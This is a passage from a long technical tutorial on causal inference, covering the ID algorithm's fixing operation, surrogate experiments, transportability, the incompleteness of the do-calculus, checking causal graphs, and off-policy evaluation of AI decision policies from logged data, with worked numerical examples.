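Shpitser's note presents the algorithm in its modern form, which replaces the seven lines with a single operation called fixing. A variable is fixable if no bidirected path joins it to any of its descendants. To fix it, we delete every arrow and bidirected edge into it and divide the current distribution by the probability of the variable given its non-descendants. The result is the distribution under an intervention that sets the variable.

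We first find the variables that lead to the outcomes without passing through a treatment, and split them into c-components. For each c-component, we try to fix every variable outside it. If we succeed for every c-component, we get the effect by multiplying the results and summing over the variables that are not outcomes.

In the smoking graph, we cannot fix smoking first, because X ↔ Y joins it to its descendant cancer. To find the cancer factor, P(y | do(x, z)), we first fix tar by dividing by P(z | x), which leaves P(x) P(y | x, z). Fixing tar also deletes the arrow from smoking to tar, so smoking no longer has any descendants and we can fix it. With everyone's tar set to 1, 35 per cent of people smoke and get cancer, and 70 per cent of those with cancer are smokers. To fix smoking, we divide 0.35 by 0.7, which gives 0.50, the cancer rate we found earlier by summing over smokers and non-smokers.

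Fixing only deletes edges, so a variable that is fixable now will stay fixable until it is fixed. A program can therefore fix any fixable variable it finds and never has to backtrack. If variables outside the c-component remain and none of them is fixable, no other order would have worked. The c-component and the larger set that remains then form a hedge. Shpitser describes failure in an equivalent way, saying that the algorithm fails exactly when it needs a c-component that it can't reduce the graph to.

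In the counterexample, fixing B leaves A without descendants, so we can fix A next. Fixing A deletes both bidirected edges, so we can also fix X, and only Y is left. If X is the only treatment, A still leads to Y through B, so we have to keep A and Y together. We can fix B, but not X, because the path X ↔ A ↔ Y joins X to its descendant Y.

### What the formulas look like

The algorithm can return long formulas with nested sums and ratios. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, worked out the forms these formulas can take by following the order in which the seven lines run. For an identifiable effect, lines 2 and 3 run at most once each at the start, and line 4 runs at most once overall. Lines 7 and 2 may then alternate several times before line 6 or line 1 ends the run.

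This pattern limits the number of calls to 3 + k(n + 1), where n is the number of variables in the graph and k is the number of parts into which line 4 splits the problem (k = 1 if line 4 doesn't run). The front-door query takes six calls, and its limit is 11. For a graph with ten variables, the number of calls can't exceed 102.

Every formula has a single outer summation, over the non-outcome variables that have a directed path to an outcome without passing through a treatment. These variables, such as tar in the front-door formula and alcohol use in the contraception formula, can be read off the graph before running the algorithm. Any other summation, such as the sum over smoking, comes from line 2 running after line 7.

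Ratios of sums can appear when line 6 or line 7 computes conditional probabilities from a distribution that earlier applications of lines 7 and 2 have changed. In the napkin graph, line 7 isolates {A, X, Y}, line 2 sums over A, and line 6 then conditions on X, which puts a sum over A in the denominator.

Whether the denominator contains a sum may depend on the order in which the algorithm numbers the variables. Lodato and colleagues prove that, with one outcome, some order avoids the sum exactly when no summed-over variable is an ancestor, in the original graph, of any remaining variable other than the outcome. The napkin graph does not meet this condition because A leads to X through B. In one of their examples, the algorithm returns a ratio of sums under one numbering and an equal formula with no ratio under another. Even when the sum does appear, it may be possible to simplify it away,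 and they prove that the whole ratio can then be removed.

They also give a simple check for errors. For each variable, we add 1 every time it appears in front of the bar in a probability (or in a probability without a bar) and subtract 1 for every sum over it. Counts in a denominator have the opposite sign. Each outcome must end up with 1 and every other variable with 0. In the front-door formula, cancer has 1, and tar and smoking each have 1 − 1 = 0. The contraception formula as printed in Shpitser and Pearl's 2008 paper fails this check because it has P(y1, w2) where it should have P(w2, y2), which gives pregnancy a count of 2 and accidents a count of 0.

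## Adding experimental data, and the limits of the do-calculus

If the ID algorithm fails, no formula can compute the effect from the observational data and the graph alone, so the researcher needs more data. An experiment on the treatment would be enough, but it may be impossible. For example, researchers can't set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can easily assign people to diets. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, asked when an experiment on one variable can be used to find the effect of another.

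### A diet trial

In their example, diet (Z) influences cholesterol (X), which influences heart disease (Y). Diet shares one hidden common cause with cholesterol and another with heart disease, so the graph is

Z → X → Y, with Z ↔ X and Z ↔ Y

Diet (Z), cholesterol (X) and heart disease (Y) form one c-component, and diet and cholesterol both lead to heart disease, so the effect of cholesterol is not identifiable from the records. Adjusting for diet blocks the path X ← Z ↔ Y but opens the path X ↔ Z ↔ Y, on which diet is a collider.

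Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people carry a gene that gives them a taste for fatty food and also raises their cholesterol. Half are under stress, independently of the gene, and stress leads people to eat fatty food and harms the heart. The share who eat a fatty diet is 10 per cent among people with neither the gene nor stress, 50 per cent among people with one and 90 per cent among people with both. The chance of high cholesterol is 10 per cent, plus 40 points for a fatty diet and 40 for the gene. The chance of heart disease is 10 per cent, plus 10 points for high cholesterol and 60 for stress. High cholesterol therefore raises the risk of heart disease by 10 points, from 40 to 50 per cent.

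| | Heart disease, high cholesterol | Heart disease, low cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Records, raw comparison | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Records, adjusted for diet | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Trial, 500 people assigned a fatty diet | 175 of 350 (0.50) | 60 of 150 (0.40) |
| Trial, 500 people assigned a lean diet | 75 of 150 (0.50) | 140 of 350 (0.40) |

The raw comparison doubles the effect and the adjusted one more than halves it. The trial gives the right answer, although it never sets anyone's cholesterol. The derivation takes two steps:

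1. P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by Rule 3, because diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol.
2. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | x, do(z)), by Rule 2, because setting the diet removes both bidirected edges and leaves no back-door path.

The napkin graph led to the same expression, with B in place of diet. There we used the measured variable A to compute the distribution that would result from setting B, whereas here the trial provides the corresponding distribution for diet directly.

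The formula holds for any value of z, so one arm of the trial would be enough. A second arm is a check on the graph. If the two arms had shown different rates of heart disease at the same cholesterol level, diet would probably affect the heart by a route other than cholesterol, which is quite likely in reality.

### When a surrogate experiment is not enough

The trial works because it cuts every hidden link between cholesterol and heart disease. If a hidden cause directly influenced both, the edge X ↔ Y would remain in the trial, and the effect would still not be identifiable. The hospital's random alerts were a surrogate experiment of this sort, and without the severity column they gave only bounds on the effect. Hünermund and Bareinboim describe a similar study, in which Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez randomly offered university employees money to attend a session on retirement plans, to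 learn how financial knowledge affects saving. People who attend for the money may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their saving.

A direct arrow from diet to heart disease causes a different problem. The trial would still give the rate of heart disease for each combination of cholesterol level and assigned diet. But P(y | do(x)) concerns people who choose their own diet, and those who choose fatty food are more often under stress. Neither the trial nor the records separate the effect of their diet from the effect of their stress.

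Bareinboim and Pearl prove that experiments on Z are enough if X intercepts every directed path from Z to Y and the effect is identifiable once we delete the arrows into Z. They also state that no other surrogate experiments can help. Hünermund and Bareinboim later presented the condition as sufficient only, and a graph with four variables shows that it isn't necessary:

W → X → Y and Z → Y, with X ↔ Z, Z ↔ W and W ↔ Y

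The arrow from Z to Y violates the condition, and the records alone are not enough because bidirected edges join all four variables. Yet the records and an experiment on Z together give

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_w P(w) P(y | x, w, do(z))

The share P(z) comes from the records and the last factor from the experiment.

### Several experiments at once

Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, allow any collection of experiments, with or without observational records. One of their examples concerns patients who may take a drug for high blood pressure (X1) and another for diabetes (X2). One trial randomised the blood-pressure drug and another randomised the diabetes drug, and doctors want to know the risk of cardiovascular disease (Y) if a patient takes both. Suppose that the blood-pressure drug affects the disease only through blood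 pressure (W), that the diabetes drug doesn't affect blood pressure, and that no hidden cause links the disease to blood pressure or to the blood-pressure drug. Then

P(y | do(x1, x2)) = Σ_w P(w | do(x1)) P(y | w, do(x2))

If 30 per cent of patients on the blood-pressure drug still have high blood pressure, and if, among patients on the diabetes drug, 20 per cent of those with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of those without it get the disease, then the risk with both drugs is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13.

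It can be just as hard to work out the effect of one action from an experiment that varies several. Lee and colleagues describe an internet company that varies two features of its site at once and wants to credit each team with the effect of its own feature. If feature 2 also influences the outcome team 1 cares about, the effect of feature 1 alone depends on how feature 2 behaves when nobody sets it, and the joint experiment contains no data on that.

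Kivva and colleagues reduced the general problem to the ordinary one in 2022. The problem splits into c-components as in the ID algorithm, and the effect is identifiable exactly when each c-component's c-factor can be computed from at least one of the available distributions alone. In the drug example, the c-factor of W can be computed from the blood-pressure trial and that of Y from the diabetes trial. Different c-components can use different experiments, but combining experiments never makes a c-factor computable if none of them is enough alone.

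Showing that an effect is not identifiable now requires two rival models that agree on every available experiment as well as on the observational data. Lee and colleagues built such models from a "thicket", which overlays one hedge for each experiment. Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions as Inputs*, repaired the construction for a single root. Lee and colleagues' models also gave some combinations of values zero probability, a flaw that Kivva's team found. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2022) replied in a correction that they had left positivity implicit, and changed the models so that every combination occurs. Kivva and colleagues had meanwhile used a different method, in which the two models have identical mechanisms and differ only in the distribution of one hidden variable. Matching the experiments then means solving a set of linear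 equations in that variable's probabilities. With either method, the 2019 conclusion stands, including its corollary that the do-calculus is complete for such collections of experiments.

### Carrying results to another population

An experiment may also have been done in a different population from the one of interest. *Causal Transportability of Experiments on Controllable Subsets of Variables* (2013) traces the theory of this problem to Pearl and Bareinboim, who in 2011 introduced the term transportability for using experiments in one population to find an effect in another where only observation is possible.

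Suppose our hospital ran the trial that assigns the drug by coin toss, and a second hospital wants to know what the drug would do for its own patients, of whom 20 per cent are severe cases instead of 50. If severity is the only difference between the two hospitals, we keep the trial's recovery rates for severe and mild patients and weight them by the second hospital's shares:

With the drug: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

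Without it: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

The drug would raise recovery there by 12 points, compared with 15 at the first hospital.

Researchers justify such a step with a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Here the node points at severity but not at recovery, so recovery is independent of the node given treatment and severity, and Rule 1 lets us use the trial's rates in the second hospital. If the second hospital also had worse nursing, the node would point at recovery too, and the trial's rates would not apply there. The right weights also depend on the graph. If Z recorded severity a week after treatment and the drug influenced it, we would weight by the share of severe cases among the second hospital's treated patients, not among all its patients.

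According to *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018), the do-calculus is complete for transportability and for surrogate experiments. These results made it natural to expect completeness in every setting. Hünermund and Bareinboim, for example, described the calculus as guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists, whether the data are observational, experimental, selectively sampled or drawn from several populations.

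### Studies that record only some variables

Most of these results assume that each study records every variable in the graph, but real studies rarely do. Lee and Shpitser give the example of a hip surgery trial that recorded only whether patients could walk afterwards. They proved that their algorithm is complete, meaning it finds every identifiable effect, if every study is "ancestral". An ancestral study records everything that influences any variable it records, apart from what the experimenters set. For other studies they gave a method that sometimes works, but they left open whether it is complete.

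Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, proved that the do-calculus itself is not complete for arbitrary studies. They first had to define what it means for the rules to be incomplete. The earlier completeness proofs each relied on a particular algorithm, and one algorithm's failure doesn't show that the rules are incomplete, because another might succeed.

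Their definition has three parts:

- An effect is **identifiable** from a causal graph and a list of distributions if any two positive models with that graph that agree on the whole list also agree on the effect.
- It is **do-identifiable** if a sequence of permitted steps turns it into an expression that contains only distributions on the list. The permitted steps are Pearl's three rules, ordinary arithmetic and four laws of probability (probabilities sum to 1, summing over a variable removes it, the chain rule, and the definition of conditional probability).
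- The do-calculus is **complete** for a kind of problem if every identifiable effect in it is do-identifiable.

The earlier results still hold under this definition. Kivva and colleagues prove that the do-calculus is complete for effects computed from P(V), for effects computed from collections of experiments that each cover all the variables, and for subgroup effects computed from such collections. The algorithms for these problems all repeat Tian's two steps, and the proof derives both steps from the rules of the do-calculus and the laws of probability.

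### An answer that no derivation reaches

Their counterexample has four measured variables and no interventions:

W ← X ↔ Z → T

Suppose we know the joint distributions P(X, Z), P(X, T) and P(Z, W), and want P(W, T). For example, the data might describe pairs of twins who live apart. X is whether the elder twin smokes and Z whether the younger does, and genes or upbringing may influence both. W is whether the elder twin has a cough and T whether the younger does, and each cough depends only on that twin's own smoking. One survey recorded whether each twin smokes, another the elder's smoking and the younger's cough, and a third the younger's smoking and the elder's cough. We want to know how often both twins have a cough.

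Suppose each variable is "yes" half the time. The twins' smoking matches in 75 per cent of pairs, the elder's smoking matches the younger's cough in 70 per cent, and the younger's smoking matches the elder's cough in 65 per cent. For such variables, the correlation is twice the share of matches, minus 1, which gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Correlations multiply along the chain from W to T, so the correlation between the coughs is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.24, and both twins cough in (1 + 0.24) / 4 = 31 per cent of pairs.

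If the twins' smoking were unrelated, all three correlations would be 0 and the formula would give 0/0, so the surveys would not show how strongly smoking affects coughing. But P(W, T) would still have only one possible value, because the coughs would be independent and both twins would cough in 25 per cent of pairs.

The general proof that the surveys determine P(W, T) is short. Fix the values w and t, and write b(x) for P(w | x) and a(z) for P(t | z). The graph implies

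P(x, t) = Σ_z P(x, z) a(z)

P(z, w) = Σ_x P(x, z) b(x)

P(w, t) = Σ_x b(x) P(x, t) = Σ_z a(z) P(z, w)

Now take a rival model with the same three survey distributions but different rates a′ and b′. Since a′ also satisfies the equation for P(x, t), we can substitute it:

P(w, t) = Σ_x b(x) Σ_z P(x, z) a′(z) = Σ_z a′(z) P(z, w)

The right-hand side is the rival model's value of P(w, t), so the two models agree. To compute the answer, we can take any solution b of the equations for P(z, w) and substitute it into Σ_x b(x) P(x, t). There may be infinitely many solutions, but they all give the same result. We needed a similar calculation for the nurses' notes on severity, but there the answer was determined only if the equations had a single solution.

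### Why the rules fail

With yes-or-no variables, every permitted step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides. A derivation uses only the graph and the list of distributions, so it would produce one fixed ratio of polynomials in the surveyed probabilities, correct for every positive model. Kivva and colleagues show that no such ratio exists. Let c, s and r be the three correlations, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the example, and suppose that a derivation gave P(W=1, T=1) = N/D, where N and D are polynomials in c, s and r. We know that the true value is (1 + rs/c) / 4 whenever c is not 0. Setting the two equal and clearing the fractions gives

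rs × D = c × (4N − D)

This holds for a region of values of c, s and r, and two polynomials that agree on a region agree everywhere. At c = 0 the right-hand side is 0, so D must be 0 for all r and s, including r = s = 0. But c = s = r = 0 describes a legitimate model, in which the twins' smoking is unrelated, and the formula has to work there too. So D can't be 0 there, a contradiction.

The permitted steps divide only by probabilities, which positivity keeps above zero, but the formula for the twins divides by a correlation, which can be zero.

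The gap seems narrower than the word "incomplete" suggests. The example involves no interventions, and the calculus lacks a way to solve simultaneous equations. Adding that to the permitted steps would make it possible to compute P(W, T). For yes-or-no variables, two formulas are enough, one for twins whose smoking is related and one for twins whose smoking isn't. Kivva and colleagues' proof still holds, and nobody has shown that solving linear equations would be enough for every other collection of studies.

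The counterexample also lies just outside the cases that Lee and Shpitser had settled. The survey of the elder twin's smoking and the younger twin's cough isn't ancestral, because it leaves out the younger twin's smoking, which influences the cough. A failed search for a derivation still proves that an effect is not identifiable if the data are P(V) or experiments that record every variable. When studies record only some of the variables, a failed search doesn't prove this in general, and researchers again need to find two models that agree on the data but disagree on the effect, as they did for all effects before 2006. No complete method is known for such data, and Kivva and colleagues expect one to require tools other than rules for rewriting expressions.

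## Knowing the causal graph

Every formula so far depends on the causal graph, and changing one edge can greatly change the answer. In the smoking example, the front-door formula gave an effect on cancer of 16 percentage points. Suppose instead that there is no genotype and smoking also causes cancer directly, giving the graph X → Z → Y with X → Y. Smoking then shares no hidden common cause with any other variable, so the raw difference of 56 points is the correct effect. Both graphs fit the records of the thousand people perfectly. A modeller who allows for both the genotype and the direct effect can say only that the effect lies between −22 and 78 points.

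### Testing a graph against the records

The simplest tests are the conditional independences that d-separation finds. Suppose that the hospital has lost its severity column, that its computer again shows doctors an alert suggesting the drug for a random half of patients, and that the drug works only by bringing down fever. With A for the alert and C for whether the fever falls, the graph is

A → X → C → Y, with X ↔ Y

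Among treated patients, and likewise among untreated patients, the fever should fall equally often with and without an alert. If severity also influenced the fever, this independence would not hold, because treatment is a collider between the alert and severity.

The graph also says that the alert influences recovery only through the drug and the fever. No conditional independence expresses this, because conditioning on either the drug or the fever opens the path A → X ↔ Y. But Thomas Verma and Pearl noticed in 1990 that a graph of this shape restricts the records in another way. Treatment and recovery form a c-component, and summing its c-factor over treatment gives the recovery rate in an experiment that sets both the alert and the fever:

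P(y | do(a), do(c)) = Σ_x P(x | a) P(y | a, x, c)

If the alert affects recovery only through the fever, it makes no difference once someone has set the fever. The sum must therefore be the same with and without an alert.

For example, suppose that the fever falls in 75 per cent of treated patients and 25 per cent of untreated ones. When it falls, 60 per cent of severe and 95 per cent of mild cases recover, and otherwise 20 and 75 per cent do. These figures agree with all the hospital's earlier ones. Among patients whose fever falls, the recovery rates are:

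| | Treated | Untreated | Weighted by shares treated and untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (60 per cent treated) | 0.688 | 0.906 | 0.775 |
| No alert (40 per cent treated) | 0.644 | 0.863 | 0.775 |

Now suppose that nurses watch patients with an alert more closely, and that this raises all their recovery rates by 4 points. The graph is then missing an arrow from A to Y, and the difference between the weighted rates, 0.815 and 0.775, would reveal an error. Testing independences would not, because the graph with the extra arrow implies the same independences. A direct effect of the drug on recovery would also make the weighted rates differ, so a failed test does not show which assumption is wrong.

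Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, a 2002 conference paper that went online later, give a general method for finding such constraints. It goes through the variables in causal order and repeats these steps for each:

1. Take the graph of the variables up to this one, and compute the c-factor of the c-component that contains it. This step can yield ordinary conditional independences.
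2. Sum the c-factor over some of the other variables in the c-component, always including any descendants they have there. According to the graph, the result depends only on the remaining variables and their parents. If the formula contains any other variable, changing that variable's value must make no difference, and this is a constraint.
3. If the remaining variables split into smaller c-components, compute the c-factor that contains the current variable and return to step 2.

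In the napkin graph (A → B → X → Y with A ↔ X and A ↔ Y), these steps produce the formula for P(y | do(x)) that we derived earlier. The formula contains b, but B affects Y only through X in this graph, so the formula must give the same number for every value of b. Researchers can test this constraint on data, even though the graph implies no conditional independences.

Tian and Pearl could not say whether their method finds every constraint of this kind. Shpitser, citing the statistician Robin Evans, reports that the c-factors reachable by fixing capture all the equality constraints that a graph with hidden variables imposes.

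### What the records cannot test

Some graphs place no constraints on the observed data. Any table of smoking, tar and cancer fits the smoking graph, because we can always invent a genotype that decides who smokes and give each genotype the table's cancer rates for smokers or non-smokers. The records therefore could never show that the front-door assumptions are wrong. The hospital's version of the graph is testable only because it includes the alert.

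A test can reject a graph, but other graphs may imply the same constraints and pass too. The hospital's records of severity, treatment and recovery fit both Z → X and X → Z, and they would fit just as well if an unrecorded variable such as wealth influenced both treatment and recovery. In general, data cannot rule out a hidden common cause of two variables joined by an arrow.

An extra variable sometimes makes this possible. Suppose the hospital has its severity column back and also records the alerts. Half the patients are severe cases whether or not there was an alert. If the drug made people severely ill, as in the rival story, the alerts would have raised the share of severe cases from 44 to 56 per cent. The records therefore rule out X → Z.

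They also rule out a further hidden common cause of treatment and recovery. Half of the severe patients who took the drug recovered, with or without an alert. If something unrecorded influenced both treatment and recovery, conditioning on treatment would make recovery depend statistically on the alert, as it does when the severity column is missing. Both conclusions assume faithfulness, because influences that happened to cancel could hide such a dependence.

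### Effects that a class of graphs determines

Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, asked which effects a researcher can compute without a graph, knowing only the conditional independences. They summarise all the graphs that imply the same independences in a single diagram, called a partial ancestral graph. It has a circle at the end of an edge wherever the graphs in the class disagree about whether an arrowhead belongs there. For the hospital with alerts and severity, the diagram is

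A ∘→ X ←∘ Z, with X → Y and Z → Y

The circle at Z means that severity may influence treatment or may only share a hidden cause with it. Jaber and colleagues call the edge from X to Y visible, meaning that no graph in the class has a hidden common cause of X and Y.

The first example in their paper has this structure. In every graph in the class, P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z), and the treatment doesn't influence Z. Averaging over severity therefore still gives recovery rates of 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it. A researcher who knew the independences but not the hospital's graph could get these rates.

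In the original hospital graph, severity has no parents and no hidden common causes, so its effect on recovery can be computed directly from the records, in which 46 per cent of severe cases recover, against 82 per cent of mild ones. The effect is no longer identifiable when only the class is known, because the class also contains graphs in which wealth influences both severity and recovery. These graphs imply the same independences, so the edge from Z to Y isn't visible.

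Jaber and colleagues adapted the three rules of the do-calculus to these diagrams and used them to build a complete algorithm, meaning that if it fails, the class contains at least one graph in which the effect is not identifiable. Jiji Zhang, one of the team, had adapted the rules in 2007, but that version missed some effects. In one example, X and Y are each joined to Z1 and Z2, which are also joined to each other, and the direction of every edge is unknown. The new rules still show that setting X has no effect on Y among cases with given values of Z1 and Z2, because Z1 and Z2 separate X from Y in every graph in the class.

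The theory assumes that the researcher knows every independence exactly. It also does not use Verma's constraints, so a class can contain graphs that the researcher could distinguish using the records, such as the alert graphs with and without an arrow from the alert to recovery.

### The economists' objections

Economists rarely use causal graphs, and Imbens explains why in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*. He thinks it is much harder to find a credible graph than to decide whether an effect is identifiable. He illustrates this with Pearl's diagram of the fumigated oat fields, where birds might eat the seeds as well as the eelworms, and fumigation might change how much food the birds find. He says that in economics seminars it is easy to argue for an arrow and difficult to convince the audience that one is absent.

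Adding a single arrow from birds to yield would make the effect of fumigation on yield unidentifiable in Pearl's example. Last year's worms, which influence both the choice of plots to fumigate and the number of birds, would then be a hidden common cause of fumigation and yield.

Imbens therefore sees little use for a method whose advantage is greatest in graphs with dozens of variables. Economists prefer a few familiar research designs, such as an instrument assigned by lottery, for which identification was worked out long ago. He quotes the economist Jason Abaluck as saying that an analysis based on a hundred-variable graph would be "totally impenetrable".

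He also objects that graphs have trouble representing assumptions about the shape of an effect. The standard example is monotonicity, which for the hospital's alerts means that no patient avoids the drug because of an alert. An alert affects recovery only through the drug, so it makes no difference to patients who would take the drug, or go without it, regardless of the alert. The whole 3-point difference in recovery between patients with and without an alert must therefore come from the 20 per cent whom the alert moves to take the drug. The drug raises their recovery rate by 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 points.

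In 1994, Imbens and Joshua Angrist published this result, which explains what the instrument formula computes when the drug's effect varies between patients. If the alert had changed treatment only for mild cases, the ratio of 0.10 would have been the average effect on the patients whom the alert influenced, not on patients in general. The do-calculus correctly implies that the average effect on all patients is not identifiable, but its rules can't use monotonicity to derive the effect on the smaller group.

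Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, make the same complaint about a wider set of assumptions. Their main example is the Generalized Roy model, in which people choose between options such as two jobs, and unmeasured differences between people influence both their choices and what they would earn. Economists can identify effects in this model by restricting how the unmeasured differences enter the choice. The do-calculus cannot use such restrictions, so it yields no formula. In *Econometric Causality* (2023), they warn that economists often give up much of what their own models can do when they adopt the do-calculus uncritically.

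Pearl replied to Imbens in a blog post, *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020), pointing out that a graph only summarizes a set of structural equations, which determine what would happen to each person under each treatment. Anyone who uses the equations can write monotonicity as the same inequality economists use. This is correct, but it defends structural equations rather than the do-calculus, whose rules use only the graph.

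Hünermund and Bareinboim would add assumptions about shapes only when the graph is not enough, and they point out that social scientists often have only qualitative knowledge of what influences what. For the hospital's alerts, the algorithm would show an analyst that the graph is not enough. The analyst would then assume monotonicity, knowing that the 15 points depend on it. This seems the best way to combine the two approaches, and Imbens's argument does not rule it out.

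Pearl concedes that there is "much truth" in what Imbens says about the shortage of convincing applications. He blames economists who warned their colleagues against using graphs, and contrasts them with epidemiologists, who now use them routinely. That may explain the shortage, but the examples are still missing. His stronger point is that most instruments in economics are valid only after the analyst adjusts for other variables, which are hard to choose without a graph. The M-shaped graph shows how easily an analyst can choose the wrong ones.

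Missing arrows are also hard to defend in work that doesn't use graphs. The alert is a valid instrument only if there is no arrow from the alert to recovery, and Imbens accepts that this assumption resembles a missing arrow. But economists are right to value designs with random assignment. Randomising the alerts guarantees that nothing influences both the alert and recovery, whereas no experiment guaranteed the missing edges in the smoking graph. Randomisation cannot stop nurses from reacting to an alert, though, so the missing arrow from the alert to recovery still needs an argument.

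### When part of the graph is wrong

Omitting a real edge from the graph can make an estimate wrong, while adding a false one usually only makes it less precise. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two valid instruments and a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome. With the correct graph, and allowing for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities, the effect lies between 0.01 and 0.41, so the treatment helps. Adding a false edge from one instrument to the outcome widens the range to between −0.23 and 0.59, and adding one from each instrument widens it to between −0.35 and 0.67. Both wider ranges contain the original one, but they also include zero, so they don't show whether the treatment helps.

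*Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) tested how often errors in a graph lead to wrong verdicts about identifiability, using 500 random graphs of six-variable linear models. When the researchers deleted 10 to 30 per cent of the hidden common causes, about 3.5 per cent of the effects that their method called identifiable were not. When they deleted arrows, the figure was below 1 per cent. The paper describes the method as remarkably robust, but 92.5 per cent of the effects were identifiable in the correct graphs, so calling every effect identifiable would have been wrong only 7.5 per cent of the time. Omitting hidden common causes therefore removed almost half of the method's advantage over a blind guess.

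The size of the error depends on which edge is wrong. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) trained neural networks on simulated scenes with traffic signals, cars and pedestrians, and gave some of them a wrong graph. Omitting the influence of signals on pedestrians made almost no difference to accuracy. Omitting their influence on cars reduced accuracy more than adding extra edges from every signal to every car and pedestrian.

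A researcher who is unsure of an arrow can also leave it unspecified. *Use What You Know* (2026) studied causal foundation models, neural networks that estimate effects directly from a new dataset and can take partial information about the graph as input. If the data couldn't reveal an arrow's direction and the researchers supplied the wrong direction, the network returned the wrong effect. The paper concludes that leaving a doubtful direction unspecified is much safer than guessing.

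Another approach is to compute the effect under every plausible graph and report the range. For the hospital without alerts, if we don't know whether severity influences treatment or treatment influences severity, the drug's effect is either 15 points or −12. As the number of uncertain arrows grows, there are soon too many possible graphs to list. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, search for the smallest and largest effects instead. Researchers specify which arrows certainly exist and which certainly don't. The program represents each remaining arrow as a number and gradually adjusts these numbers to lower or raise the estimated effect, with a penalty for cycles.

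In simulations, the resulting range contained the true effect at least 97 per cent of the time, but it was on average more than twice as wide as necessary. Padh and colleagues also tried the method on data from a trial of home visits for babies with low birth weight. They removed some families to create bias and used simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect was 4.7. To find out which arrows were certain, they ran a standard program that learns graphs from data, putting the variables in several different orders because the order can affect the output. They kept the arrows that always appeared and ruled out those that never did. The range was 2.4 to 7.2, with each end uncertain by about 2.

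The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which Padh and colleagues acknowledge is almost never true in practice. In the smoking example, if smoking certainly comes before tar and cancer, every graph available to the program gives an effect of 56 points. If the genotype exists, the correct effect is 16 points, which the program would never output.

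## Effects of an AI system's decisions estimated from logged data

Many AI systems learn to make decisions from logged data, which are records of decisions made under an earlier policy and their outcomes. Suppose that the hospital wants a program to decide who gets the drug, and that its records are missing the severity column. The program learns P(Y | X) from these records, in which 58 per cent of treated patients recovered, against 70 per cent of untreated ones. It therefore withholds the drug from everyone, and 55 per cent of patients recover, whereas 70 per cent would have recovered if everyone had been given the drug.

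Neither more records of the same kind nor a test on held-out records would reveal the mistake. The figures of 0.58 and 0.70 are correct while doctors choose who gets the drug, but not after the program takes over, because the untreated patients are then no longer mostly mild cases. The hospital can discover this before switching the program on only if the drug's effect is identifiable from its records and what it knows about the graph.

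The same thing happens to programs that make long series of decisions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an environment in which the best rule is to choose the action that matches the current state. Fitting the standard model to records of someone else's choices gives the opposite rule, however many records there are. The standard model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In this example, both the records and experimental data satisfy that assumption, so a learner could not tell which kind of data it has by checking whether the assumption holds.

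### Policies as interventions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each set of observations. Adopting a policy π is an intervention that replaces the equation for the action X with this rule and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, we delete the arrows into X and draw new ones from the variables that the policy uses. Setting X to a fixed value is the special case in which the policy chooses the same action whatever the observations.

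If the policy uses variables Z that X does not influence, then

P(y | do(π)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_x π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

The value of a policy is the average outcome it would produce. With the severity column restored, the formula gives these values for the hospital:

| Who gets the drug | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.70 |
| Severe cases only | 0.65 |
| The doctors' own choices | 0.64 |
| Mild cases only | 0.60 |
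| Nobody | 0.55 |

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data logged under another. The usual method is a form of inverse probability weighting that weights each case by π(x | z) / P(x | z), the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For the policy of treating only severe cases, treated severe patients and untreated mild patients each get a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and everyone else gets 0. The 200 and 320 recoveries in those two groups then count as 250 and 400, for a total of 650 in a thousand, as in the table.

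### No unmeasured confounding

The weights are correct only if no unrecorded variable affected both the old policy's choices and the outcome. Researchers call this assumption "no unmeasured confounding". Bareinboim and colleagues define it as requiring that the recorded history include every measured parent of the action and that the action's disturbance be independent of the disturbances of all other variables. On the graph, the second requirement means that no bidirected edge touches the action.

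The back-door criterion is weaker than the strict assumption. Suppose poor patients arrive more severely ill and doctors also consider wealth when prescribing the drug, but wealth does not otherwise affect recovery. If nobody recorded wealth, it is a hidden common cause of treatment and severity, so the strict assumption fails. Adjusting for severity still blocks the path from treatment through wealth to recovery, so the weights still give the right answer. Bareinboim and colleagues recommend working from the graph because they find the strict assumption opaque and impossible to test in practice. It can sometimes be tested with an extra variable, as the hospital's random alerts showed, but few logs contain one.

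A policy's value may also be identifiable when no adjustment works. In the smoking graph, the front-door formula gave a cancer rate of 0.48 if everyone smoked and 0.32 if nobody did. Under a policy that made a random quarter of people smoke, the rate would therefore be 0.25 × 0.48 + 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.36.

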